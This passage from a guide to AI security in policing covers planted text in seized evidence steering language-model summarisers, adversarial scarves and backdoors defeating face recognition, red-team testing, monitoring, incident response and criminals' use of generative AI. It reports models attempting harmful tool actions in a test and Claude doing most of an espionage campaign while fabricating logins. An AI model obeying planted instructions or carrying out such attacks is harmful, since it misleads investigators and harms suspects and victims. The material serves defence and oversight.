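Some assistants can't be cut off from other systems. For these, a force can follow the Police Digital Service's language-model standard and also apply David C's recommendation to reduce a model's privileges to those of the person whose text it is processing. An assistant that reads online crime reports would then have no more access to police records than a member of the public. The UK government's voluntary code on AI security similarly calls for an AI system to have only the permissions it needs.

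Removing a capability from an assistant works better than restricting how the assistant uses it. The tool rules in Amazon's test blocked only 8 of the 116 harmful actions that two of the models attempted, because most of those actions used a tool the task required. Without a network connection, the model in the forensic experiment couldn't have contacted the suspect's web address. Asking the examiner to approve each action offers weaker protection. The software in that experiment asked for approval by default, but it also let the examiner allow everything with one click, and an examiner facing dozens of requests will be tempted to do that.

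Nobody can investigate an attack without logs, although logs don't stop one. David C suggests recording the model's full input and output and every use of a tool. He also suggests watching for failed attempts, since attackers usually have to refine their wording. Failed attempts are most useful as a warning sign for an online reporting service, which a stranger can probe repeatedly.

### Checking summaries against the source

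A person can compare the summary with the evidence, but how well this works depends on how they do it. Adams and colleagues studied supervisors who approve police reports. According to the ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group, 92 senior officers who had approved reports for an average of 22 years reviewed 80 reports, 20 of which came from Draft One. They did no better than chance at identifying the ones AI had helped write. They also rated the AI reports as less complete but still approved them. The study didn't involve attacks, but it suggests that a supervisor's signature is a poor safeguard against missing information.

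Links from each statement to the original message make checking much faster. An officer can open the link and see whether the message supports the statement, which catches invented claims and many false leads. Links don't help an officer find an omitted message, because no statement links to it, and random checks will usually miss it too.

To find omissions, the force needs a second way to search the evidence that doesn't involve the model. A conventional program can list every bank transfer, every contact and every message containing certain names. An officer then compares the list with the summary and asks why anything important was left out. This still misses facts that nobody thought to search for, such as a meeting arranged in slang. When a case depends on something being absent from a phone, somebody has to read the relevant conversations in full.

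Evidence and reports can also contain hidden text. An examiner who opens a document cannot see white writing on a white page, but the model receives it with everything else. Examiners should therefore be able to see the text exactly as the model received it.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary error

Language models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In January 2026, news spread of a draft police report from Heber City, Utah, that said an officer had turned into a frog. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) says that the body camera had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* from a television. Models also invent things with no basis in the recording or file. Breitinger and colleagues cite tests in which models described files that weren't in the evidence.

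To find the cause of an error, an examiner can take these steps:

1. Preserve the model's exact input, the officer's request, the supplier's built-in instructions, the model version and settings, and the original output.
2. Look for the source of the error. If nothing in the input supports a false statement, the model probably invented it. If something is missing from the summary, check that it reached the model, because software can cut off a long file without warning.
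3. Extract all the text from the files involved, including anything invisible on screen, and look for passages that address an AI system or tell the reader what to conclude.
4. Run the summary again many times, with the suspicious file and with a harmless file of the same length in its place.

If a payment is missing from 17 of 20 summaries made with the suspicious file but only 2 of 20 made with a harmless replacement, the suspicious file is very likely causing the omission. If the payment is missing about equally often in both sets, the model's ordinary unreliability is the likelier explanation. The replacement has to be the same length as the suspicious file because models tend to overlook more as their input gets longer.

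The examiner can do this only if the force has kept the records. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, California's SB 524 requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as the official report, and to maintain an audit trail of who used AI and which footage the AI drew on. An examiner also needs the model version and its full input, since a rerun on an updated model may not reproduce the error.

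Even a clear result from the reruns doesn't prove an attack. Removing the film's soundtrack would presumably have removed the frog too, although the soundtrack wasn't an attack. To show intent, investigators have to find out who wrote the passage, when, and for what reader. The phone's owner may not be the author, because anyone who could message them could have planted text to incriminate them. The text may also not have been meant for police. Some job applicants hide instructions in their CVs to influence recruiters' software, and such a CV on a seized laptop could mislead a police summariser by accident.

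## Buying, approving and monitoring AI systems, and handling an attack

After a suspected attack, an examiner can rerun a model only if the force still has the version in use at the time and the right to use it. When a supplier owns the model, both depend on a contract the force signed long before the attack. When a force buys live face recognition software, for example, its decisions will affect how well it can test the software, notice an attack and work out what happened.

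### Buying ready-made or building

Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* reports that PROBabLE Futures, a university research project, identified 70 AI tools across policing and the courts, 27 of them live. More than half came from commercial suppliers.

The College of Policing describes three ways to obtain a tool. The table combines its advice on modifying and explaining a tool with the likely consequences for security testing.

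| Route | Testing | Repair | Cost to the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy ready-made | Mostly by trying inputs and watching outputs, unless the supplier grants more access | The supplier decides; the force has little scope to retrain the model or reduce bias | Needs the least technical skill |
| Build with a supplier | Officers and staff can help design the tests | Easier to modify, and the force can keep the intellectual property | Can take more time and money |
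| Build in-house | Staff can inspect everything they wrote | The force can fix its own work and explain it better | Needs data engineers and data scientists, and the result may be hard to extend |

A force that builds its own system from somebody else's model has less control than the table suggests. The College's example of in-house work that most forces could do is customising a GPT, a general-purpose language model. The force would control the instructions and the documents, but it couldn't inspect the original training data or remove a backdoor.

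A force that builds its own AI system also takes on extra duties under the UK's voluntary code on AI security. The code treats a force that only runs a bought system as a "system operator". If the force adapts a model, for example by fine-tuning it on crime reports, it becomes a "developer" too. It then has to keep an audit trail of its data and models and train its staff in secure coding.

The College advises forces to prefer tools that others have already tested. This saves money and lets forces share warnings, but an evasion that works on one force's copy will probably work on the others' too. PoliceAI's planned AI Lab will compare commercial and open-source models in British policing conditions, according to Digital Watch's *UK to launch national centre for AI in policing*. PoliceAI leaves cybersecurity to others, so a good result from the Lab doesn't replace an attack test.

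Few forces could gather enough face images to train a competitive matcher, so the force in this example buys one ready-made. It therefore has to use the contract to secure the rights it would have had as the system's owner.

### What the contract should secure

| Subject | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Test access | Permission for the force, or testers it chooses, to attack a copy of the system before purchase and after each update |
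| Provenance | The sources of the training data and base model, and a cryptographic hash of every released file |
| Updates | Advance notice, a preview version, and the right to keep the old version until tests finish |
| Incidents | Notice within a fixed number of hours, including when the attack hit another customer |
| Logs | Full records that the force can read without the supplier's software |
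| Force data | A list of every purpose the supplier will use it for, and separation from other customers' data |
| Evidence | A preserved copy of any model version that a court may need |
| Withdrawal | The right to suspend use at once without a penalty, export all data and get help moving to another product |

The College of Policing's *Selecting and working with suppliers* (2025) has a security checklist that covers several of these subjects, including version control, how the supplier uses the force's data and whether that data stays in the UK. It doesn't mention where the model's training data came from or who can read the logs. The College calls the list non-exhaustive, and a force that copied it into a contract unchanged would struggle to investigate a backdoor.

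A right to withdraw is of little use if the force has no alternative. To avoid dependence on one supplier, the College suggests rolling short-term contracts, open standards and a fixed end date by which the supplier must pass on its knowledge. However, a supplier on a short contract has less reason to open its model to testers, because it may lose the work next year.

### The UK code and the European standard

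The UK government organised its code into 13 principles that run from design to disposal. The word "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, though the whole code is voluntary. Operators shall test a system before using it, log what the system and its users do, and prepare and test plans for incidents and recovery. Several protections that matter greatly to police are only recommendations:

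- using independent security testers with relevant AI skills;
- analysing the logs for unusual behaviour;
- being able to restore a "known good state", meaning an earlier version that worked properly;
- treating a major update as a new model that needs a new security test.

A supplier could therefore meet every requirement and omit all four. A force can close this gap by making them obligations in the contract.

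The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and then into a full European standard. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025) keeps the 13 principles and nearly all the wording, including the weak "should" provisions. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw anything that conflicted. The standard helps buyers mainly in practical ways, because a contract can cite it by number and ETSI has companion documents with worked examples and a method for checking that a system conforms.

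### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will legally require "high-risk" systems to be secure. Annex III lists these systems by purpose, including remote biometric identification, which covers the software in this example, and several law enforcement uses, such as evaluating the reliability of evidence. Some of a police force's AI tools may not be on the list.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Suppliers must state the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must include measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and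 attacks on confidentiality. For systems that keep learning in use, developers must also limit feedback loops like the one in predictive policing.

Article 15 gives no figures, so a supplier and a customer could disagree about whether missing 20% of disguised people is "appropriate". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte and colleagues, 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and suggests that technical standards and agreed measurement methods could help address them.

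Much published guidance gives the wrong start date. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier. The explainer *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to unfinished standards and a shortage of approved assessment bodies. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives these dates:

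- Article 15 applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.
- A system already on the market or in service by then is exempt at first, unless its design changes significantly after that date.
- Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A European force that starts using an existing product in 2027 may therefore have to wait until 2030 for Article 15 to protect it. The exemption could also discourage a supplier from redesigning an old product, even to make it safer.

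The standard meant to specify how to meet Article 15 is still a draft. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, went out for comment in May 2026, and publication is listed for January 2027. It covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to each kind of attack, along with adversarial tests, red-team tests and acceptance criteria. A supplier may replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable if it justifies the alternative in writing. Once the EU formally cites such a standard, regulators presume that a product that meets it also complies with the law. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that AI Act standards can skip the final vote if the consultation goes well, with comments held over for the next edition. The first edition may therefore be published with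 known weaknesses.

Suppliers can also show compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, a high-risk system that meets this act also counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as its declaration of conformity covers them. A buyer should check that the declaration covers attacks on the model as well as ordinary hacking.

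### The UK and the United States

The UK has no equivalent of Article 15. Its forces have the voluntary code, the College's guidance and a general duty under data protection law to keep personal data secure. The EU Act doesn't bind them, but a supplier that sells the same product in the EU will have to prepare technical documents for it, which a British force can ask to see.

The United States has no federal counterpart either. In April 2025 the White House told federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to test "high-impact" AI before use and monitor it afterwards. The memorandum doesn't bind the city and county forces that do most American policing. Forces that use the FBI's criminal justice data must follow its CJIS Security Policy, which sets conventional controls such as multi-factor authentication. Some states add their own rules. California, for example, requires forces to keep the first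 AI draft of a police report.

British guidance is more specific to police AI than anything that binds most American forces, but much of it is advisory. In both countries, a force will usually have to rely on its contract to make a supplier disclose an attack or allow a test.

### Paying people to attack the system

The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* (2025) requires forces to test every machine-learning tool on their own data, however much others have tested it. It also describes red-teaming by a force's security staff or by independent companies accredited under the National Cyber Security Centre's CHECK scheme. CHECK accredits penetration testers, so a force should also ask whether the company has attacked this kind of model before.

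The force can commission two kinds of attack test for the face recognition software. A fixed test repeats the same attempts with disguises, photographs and screens each time, so that staff can compare versions of the software. An open-ended test gives the attackers a budget and a set period, such as two weeks, to find whatever works, including tricking an administrator into deleting someone from the watchlist. The force has to state what the attackers know. They might start with only public information and later receive the supplier's manuals or a copy of the model. The College notes that red-teaming also tests the organisation's response, so the control room shouldn't know when the attack will happen.

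The force needs to set the pass mark before it sees the results. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and the software passes when no more than *c* of *n* attacks succeed, then

P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to *c*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attacks from *n*. Suppose the force would accept software that attackers beat 5% of the time, but not software that they beat 20% of the time. With 10 attempts and no more than one success allowed, the worse software still passes 38% of the time. With 50 attempts and no more than five successes allowed, it passes only 5% of the time, while the better software passes 96% of the time. The formula assumes independent attempts, which suits the fixed test only if the disguises and volunteers vary. It doesn't suit the open-ended test, where one repeatable method of deleting watchlist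 entries should be enough to fail the system.

The College rightly warns against judging a tool by accuracy, the share of all its answers that are correct. If 10 of 10,000 passers-by are wanted, software that never raises an alert is 99.9% accurate. The College recommends precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of wanted people found). Its one-line description of these measures covers correct predictions and false positives but leaves out misses (false negatives), the errors that people cause when they evade the system. It later tells forces to weigh the harm of false negatives. A contract should state recall as a separate figure.

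Language-model tools need other measures. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*, report on a workshop where police, officials, companies and academics tried out transcription, translation and summarising systems. Participants distrusted word error rate, the usual score for transcripts:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

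If software transcribing a 1,000-word interview drops only the "not" from "I did not touch him", its error rate is 0.1%, compared with 5% if it drops only 50 "ums". Someone therefore has to read the errors and judge how serious each one is.

The workshop also favoured real police data over invented examples, which may lack accents, shouting or background noise. Using real data in an attack test would expose victims' records to outside testers. A force can limit this exposure by having vetted testers work on its premises, using copies of closed cases with attacks planted in them. The workshop's recommendations are informed opinion, since the brief doesn't measure how much better real data is at revealing faults.

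If the software passes, a small group of officers tries it in real conditions without letting its output affect the public. The College requires the force to lock the model first so it can't keep learning during the trial. The head of information security and the chief constable must both approve its use.

### Monitoring after launch

The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* recommends a named product manager, regular retests, and thresholds that trigger a human review. Live face recognition gives no alert when it misses someone on the watchlist, so a force cannot count misses from its alerts. To estimate how many people the system misses, the force can repeat its volunteer test at each deployment, with people on a test watchlist walking past the cameras.

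Suppose volunteers make 100 walks a month and the software normally misses 10% of them. If the force orders a review whenever the software misses 18 or more, chance alone will trigger a review in about 1% of months. If the true miss rate doubles to 20%, the force will order a review in about 73% of months. A lower threshold would catch more real changes but cause more needless reviews.

An AI system's results can get worse without an attack. The College distinguishes data drift, a change in the material a model receives, from concept drift, a change in the relationship between that material and the right answer. More people wearing winter scarves would be data drift. The cause might also be a fault, such as a dirty lens or a wrong setting. Nolte and colleagues note that both hostile and ordinary causes can affect the model, its inputs or its training data, so worse results alone don't show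 that there was an attack.

To narrow the search quickly, staff compare the model file's hash with the one they recorded at approval, then run a stored set of test pictures through the system.

| Model file | Stored test | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Any result | An unannounced update, or tampering | Compare the file with the supplier's signed release |
| Unchanged | Worse | A change around the model, such as a new threshold or faulty software | Check the settings and who altered them |
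| Unchanged | Unchanged | Different inputs, from drift, a camera fault or evasion | Look at which people the system missed, where and when |

Drift usually affects many unrelated people and builds up over weeks. A camera fault affects everyone who passes that camera. Evasion is more likely when the misses involve a few people who know each other, wear or carry the same thing, and benefit from being missed. These signs aren't conclusive, since members of a football club also know each other and wear the same scarf. A backdoor present at approval would pass both checks, so normal results don't rule one out.

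### After a suspected attack

Suppose an officer watching CCTV recognises a wanted man walking past the camera with no alert. Three of his associates have also passed it that month, all wearing the same patterned scarf. The force should take these steps:

1. Preserve the model file, its version and settings, the watchlist, the recordings and the access logs. Tell the supplier to preserve its own records and install no fixes yet.
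2. Decide whether to keep the system running, and move its work to people if necessary.
3. Find the cause by working on copies.
4. Identify which past decisions the attack could have affected, and review the most serious first.
5. Tell prosecutors, regulators, the supplier and other forces that use the product.
6. Restore a version known to work, repeat the acceptance tests and only then return to normal use.

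The decision in the second step depends on the attack. Scarves that prevent alerts don't make the remaining alerts less reliable, so the force could leave the system on and put more officers beside the camera. If someone has altered the watchlist, officers may stop an innocent person, so the force should switch the system off at once. The College advises forces to work out beforehand which other systems would fail if they switched one off.

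Manual work will also be slower than it was before the force bought the tool, because a force that has moved staff away from reading phone evidence can't get them back in a day. Practising the fallback once a year would show how large the backlog would become and which cases have to come first.

To examine the model, the force can record volunteers wearing the patterned scarf and then a plain one of the same shape. If the system misses them far more often in the patterned scarf, the pattern is very likely responsible. Examiners then run the recordings through an earlier version of the model and an unrelated model. If the pattern defeats all three, it probably exploits a weakness that face matchers share. If it defeats only the current version, they should look for a backdoor or a stolen copy of the model. Someone independent of the supplier should do this work, because the supplier has a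 commercial interest in the result.

The review of past decisions goes back to the last test the system passed. If it passed on 1 September and the force became suspicious on 10 November, the review covers those ten weeks, or longer if the September test couldn't have detected the attack. If the attack could have caused false matches, reviewers begin with people in custody, then cases awaiting trial, then convictions. If it only caused the system to miss people, they look for wanted people it failed to flag. That may be impossible if the force deletes the faces of everyone who triggers no alert, as it should for privacy. The force may still have ordinary CCTV footage, but searching it would intrude on thousands of people and need its own legal basis.

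*prEN 18229-1* (2026), CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard on logging, covers records that such a review needs. It includes special records for remote biometric identification: when the system was in use, the reference database, the input data and the people who reviewed the results. The reviewers' names are important because an officer who approved a false match may remember why.

The College tells forces to work closely with the Crown Prosecution Service on any tool that may affect evidence. After an attack, the force should alert prosecutors without waiting to be certain of the cause, because a trial may already be under way. In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose material that could reasonably undermine their case or help the defence, and an attack on a tool that produced evidence could easily qualify. If the attack exposed or altered personal data, the force normally has 72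 hours from discovering the breach to tell the data protection regulator. An evasion attack that exposed no data might not trigger that duty, but telling the regulator anyway would make later questions easier to answer.

### Publishing test results

The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* calls for police AI to be transparent and robustly assessed before use. The College of Policing's *Data-driven technologies* tells forces to keep a public register of the technologies they use, and to share sensitive details securely with oversight bodies when they can't publish them. The College's *Governance* (2025) asks forces to balance openness against cybersecurity risks, but leaves each force to decide how.

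Supporters of publishing test results can argue that secrecy protects bad products as well as good ones. If forces keep their results to themselves, one may buy software that another has already found easy to deceive. A defendant can't challenge a match without knowing how often the system is wrong. Determined attackers may also learn little from the results, since they can buy the same product or practise on a similar model.

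The case for withholding results is strongest while a weakness has no fix. If a report revealed that one brand of £20 sunglasses defeats the camera, any reader could exploit the flaw until the force replaced the software, which may take a year. Even a table of miss rates by disguise would help a wanted person choose an effective one.

As a compromise, a force could follow the example of NIST, which published error rates from its test of presentation-attack detectors but kept the hardest attacks secret. The force could publish the product and version, the test date, who carried out the test, the overall miss and false-alert rates, and whether the system met its pass mark. It would withhold the methods from the public but give them to the supplier, an oversight body and other forces. It would also set a date to reconsider publishing them, because a temporary restriction can easily become permanent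 without one.

The arrangement depends on an oversight body that can understand the results. The College recommends that ethics committees include people who know computer science and information security. A committee without them would have to accept the force's word. Experts for the defence need more detail than the public does. A court can allow an expert to test the preserved model confidentially, and a judge can decide whether a method is too sensitive to disclose. A force that refuses all access may be unable to use the evidence.

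The UK code also requires developers and operators to publish a way for outsiders to report weaknesses. A researcher who finds that a scarf defeats the camera can then report the flaw before posting about it online.

### Retiring the system

When the force replaces the software, the code requires it to delete the data and configuration details securely. The supplier should also securely delete its copies, especially any model it trained on the force's pictures, because an attacker might recover faces from it. But someone convicted with the system's help may appeal years later, and an expert would then need the version that produced the match. The force should therefore keep a sealed, offline copy of each version it relied on in court, with its settings and logs, for as long as it keeps the case file. The contract has to allow this, because a licence that ends with the subscription could oblige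 the force to destroy evidence.

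## Assessing how criminals use generative AI

A police force can search its own logs for signs of an attack on its face matcher, but it has no such log for a fraudster who clones a voice at home and phones a pensioner. To judge how much AI-enabled crime it faces, a force has to combine its own cases with figures from other bodies. In figures published in 2026, 2% of complaints to the FBI about internet crime mentioned AI, while INTERPOL's headline figure was that AI enables 55% of African cybercrime. The two organisations counted different things, so the figures are almost no help in judging whether AI-enabled crime is worse in Africa.

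A useful threat assessment assesses each crime type separately. It sets out what AI does in the offence, how common that is, how reliable the figures are and what has changed since the last assessment. A single rating for "AI crime" wouldn't help anyone decide where to put staff, because the findings for investment fraud and ransomware have little in common.

### What "AI-linked" means in each source

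The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints that the public made to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). According to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, it was the first edition with a section on AI. The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions AI, even if nobody has established that the offender used it.

Europol, the EU's police agency, publishes an Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) every year. The 2026 edition, *The evolving threat landscape*, draws mainly on intelligence from major investigations that Europol supported in 2025. Europol describes the data as primarily qualitative, so although the IOCTA is good evidence that criminals use AI in a particular way, it can't show the share of cases in which they do. Major investigations also tend to involve large groups working across borders,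 so the IOCTA is less likely to cover lone offenders who use chatbots.

INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of police and other agencies in 36 countries about what they had seen in 2025, and on data from private security companies.

Some figures on child abuse come from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of suspected abuse, mostly from online platforms. Others come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity whose analysts examine the material itself. AI companies such as Anthropic also publish accounts of people they have caught misusing their models.

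| Source | What it counts | Who supplies the information | What makes a case AI-linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints | Members of the public | The complaint mentions AI |
| INTERPOL | Countries' survey answers | Police and other agencies | The country says it sees AI in cases |
| Europol | Nothing for AI overall; it describes cases | Investigators and analysts | They found criminals using AI |
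| NCMEC | Reports | Mostly online platforms | The report has some connection with AI |
| IWF | Images and videos | Its own analysts | The analyst judges that AI made the material |
| AI companies | Cases they choose to publish | Their own staff | Someone misused the company's model |

These figures use different units and their cases overlap, so adding them together would not give a valid total. One fraudster may lead to 500 complaints to the FBI, one European investigation and one closed account at an AI company. The FBI also passed more than 5,700 sexual extortion submissions about minors to NCMEC in 2025, so the same child can appear in both sets of statistics. Europol also quotes NCMEC, so a force that finds the same trend in two reports should check whether both took it from the same source.

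### How a survey answer became 55%

INTERPOL asked countries how often they had observed AI in cybercrime cases. Of those that replied, 47% chose "occasionally" and 8% chose "frequently". INTERPOL added these shares of countries and concluded that 55% of cybercrime cases in 2025 involved AI. In an August press release, INTERPOL (2026) announced that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa".

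The percentages are almost certainly shares of countries, since 17 of 36 is 47% and 3 of 36 is 8%. A country that sees AI in one case out of a hundred could honestly answer "occasionally". Suppose the 17 countries saw it in 5% of their cases, the three in 40% and the rest in none. If every country had the same number of cases, the share involving AI would be

(17 × 5% + 3 × 40%) ÷ 36 = 5.7%

The true share could be higher or lower than 55%, and the survey doesn't show which. Many respondents may also have been unable to tell whether AI was used, as only 22% of digital forensic units had a working knowledge of AI-driven threats. INTERPOL describes the 55% as a dramatic increase on previous years but gives no earlier figure.

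INTERPOL (2026) also went beyond its survey results when it announced its report on Asia and the South Pacific. It said that cybercrime accounts for over 30% of all recorded crime across the region, but the survey found that more than half of the countries reported such a share.

Comparisons between years are also unreliable. In the previous Africa edition, INTERPOL (2025) put cybercrime above 30% of reported crime in Western and Eastern Africa, while the 2026 edition put it above 30% in Western and Southern Africa. Crime may have shifted, but a different set of respondents could also explain the change, because only 56% of East African countries answered the latest survey, compared with 94% in West Africa.

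An assessment can still use the survey if it reports the result as a number of countries. About 20 of 36 countries said they see AI in cybercrime at least occasionally.

### What the FBI's 2% misses

In 2025 the FBI received 1,008,597 complaints, of which 22,364 (2.2%) mentioned AI. Those complaints accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

The label excludes every victim who didn't notice the AI, and the FBI acknowledges that many don't. It also includes cases where the offender may not have used AI. Someone who put their savings into a bogus "AI trading" product will probably mention AI in the complaint, even if a person wrote every message. INTERPOL describes African frauds that sold this kind of product.

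Let *a* be the true share of complaints in which the offender used AI, *r* the share of those victims who mention it, and *m* the share of other victims who mention AI anyway. Then

share that mentions AI = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *m*

The table solves this for *a* with the observed 2.2%. The values of *r* and *m* are guesses.

| Victims of AI-enabled crime who mention AI | True share if nobody else mentions AI | True share if 1% of other victims do |
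|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4% | 2.5% |
| 1 in 4 | 9% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 22% | 14% |

The same 2.2% is therefore compatible with AI playing a part in one complaint in 40 or in more than one in five. To narrow the range, someone would have to investigate how the offenders worked in a sample of complaints.

The breakdown by crime type also omits about 40% of the AI-related complaints, since its figures add up to only 13,496. There is no trend to report either, because the FBI didn't record the AI label in 2023 or 2024.

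### Fraud and impersonation

Fraudsters use language models to write conversation scripts for call centres, adapt a story to each victim and help with programming, according to Europol. They also use AI to impersonate bank helpdesks and police officers. The FBI describes cloned voices of relatives in distress, fake dating profiles and videos in which a celebrity or chief executive appears to endorse an investment. INTERPOL reports that a deepfake of a well-known figure in Uganda promoted a scheme that took more than $2 million before the authorities intervened.

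The newest of these uses is the voice chatbot that screens potential victims. A fraud centre is limited by its operators' time, and they spend most of it on people who hang up or never pay. A chatbot can make the first calls and pass on only the people who seem willing to talk. Europol reports that fraud centres increasingly use these chatbots on an industrial scale.

This table, worked out from the FBI's figures, gives the complaints and losses in several types of fraud that victims linked to AI.

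| Crime type | Complaints that mention AI | Share of that crime's complaints | Losses in those complaints | Share of that crime's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fake jobs and job applicants | 691 | 2.8% | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Romance and family-emergency fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | 1.2% | $19 million | 0.9% |
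| Impersonating government officials | 260 | 0.8% | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Phishing | 803 | 0.4% | $10 million | 4.8% |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier by email to redirect a payment. This fraud and phishing have some of the lowest shares in the table, although both consist largely of text that language models write well. Investment fraud has the highest share, perhaps because victims see a fake video or hear the word "AI" in the sales pitch. The percentages probably measure how visible AI is to victims more than how often criminals use it, so a force shouldn't conclude from them that most phishing emails are still written by hand.

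Complainants aged 60 and over made 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 each.

Figures from Africa suggest that fraud has grown mainly by reaching more people. According to INTERPOL, reported losses to cybercrime rose from $192 million in one year to $484 million in the next, while the number of identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. The average loss per victim barely changed, from about $5,500 to $5,600. INTERPOL attributes the rise in victims primarily to AI-assisted scams, stolen logins and automated deception. However, better recording could produce the same pattern. INTERPOL also estimates the total damage in 2025 at no less than $5 billion, about ten times the reported losses.

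Fraudsters who use AI still need a phone number or account to contact victims from. Europol describes a network of seven Latvians who ran about 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards and rented out the numbers. Customers used them to create more than 49 million online accounts. An assessment that covers only AI would leave out the number rental that many of these frauds rely on.

### AI-made CSAM and sexual extortion

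Europol distinguishes fully synthetic child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which a model creates from a text description, from partly synthetic CSAM, which someone makes by altering an existing picture. Offenders often run models on their own computers, where no company can refuse a request. Others buy the material. A Danish-led investigation found a subscription service, run by one man, that had customers in 29 countries and about 1,500 members in its discussion community.

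The IWF has the best count of AI-made material because its analysts look at each item. It found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. Video generators improved greatly in that time, so a steep rise is believable, but the count depends on where analysts search and what people report to them. It also leaves out any fake that analysts mistake for genuine.

NCMEC's number is much larger and much harder to interpret. Its AI-related reports rose from about 67,000 in 2024 to more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in data it had gathered for training AI models. The 2025 total therefore mainly reflects one company's search of its training data and is not a count of AI-made images.

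Sexual extortion used to depend on the offender getting an intimate picture from the victim, or claiming to have one. With an image generator, an offender can now make a fake one from an ordinary social media photograph, so even a child who has never sent anyone an intimate picture can be blackmailed.

Europol notes that reports of financial sexual extortion to NCMEC rose 70%, from 13,842 in the first half of 2024 to 23,593 in the first half of 2025. The figures don't separate cases that involved AI. In the FBI's data, 2% of extortion complaints and 3% of complaints about crimes against children mention AI. Victims may not know how an offender made a picture, but they usually know whether they posed for it, so this is one crime where asking victims would produce a fairly good figure.

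INTERPOL discusses sexual extortion in Africa under a heading about AI-powered attacks and cites 600,000 detections by TrendAI, a security company. Most came from a network of infected computers that sent mass emails threatening to publish intimate content. Such emails require no picture, real or generated, so an assessment should count the 600,000 detections as mass-mailed threats rather than deepfakes.

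### Hacking and ransomware

Criminals use ransomware to lock a victim's files, then demand money to unlock them or to keep stolen data private. Europol observed more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. Leaked programs from older groups and AI tools that assemble code make it easier for criminals to start a new brand or change an existing one. Some groups also offer AI features to attract affiliates, the criminals who carry out attacks with a group's software and share the ransom.

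The evidence that the ransomware itself runs on AI is weaker. INTERPOL refers to AI-driven variants associated with two groups, Qilin and Akira. Europol's accounts of the same groups don't mention AI. They describe generous terms for affiliates, old criminal ties and flaws in remote-access products. INTERPOL also presents PromptLock, a program that uses a language model to write its own malicious code, as an emerging strain, but explains three pages later that it is a concept created in academia. An assessment should record PromptLock as a demonstration that such software is possible.

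Only 16 of the FBI's 3,611 ransomware complaints mention AI, and those 16 report no losses. These figures are close to useless as a measure of AI's role in ransomware, because a company that finds its files locked sees the ransom note but not the tools the attacker used to get in. The FBI's ransomware losses also normally exclude lost business, staff time and repairs.

The best evidence of what AI does during an intrusion comes from AI companies, which can read the offender's requests. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The criminal also used the model to help decide which data to take and how much to demand. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, describes a group that the company believed was sponsored by the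 Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 targets and got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, though it sometimes made up login details or presented public information as secret.

All these sources describe 2025 or earlier, and hacking has changed since. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The centre judged the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*).

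Neither warning includes a rate that a force can put in a table, but both justify raising the likelihood score for attacks on the force's own systems without waiting for the 2026 annual reports, particularly if the force is slow to install security updates.

### False identities

Synthetic identities mix real personal details with invented ones, and may include an AI-made face. INTERPOL reports that criminals in Africa use them to open bank accounts, take out mobile loans and register SIM cards. The person doesn't exist, so nobody notices a strange entry on their bank statement and reports it. Victim reports will therefore undercount this crime more than most.

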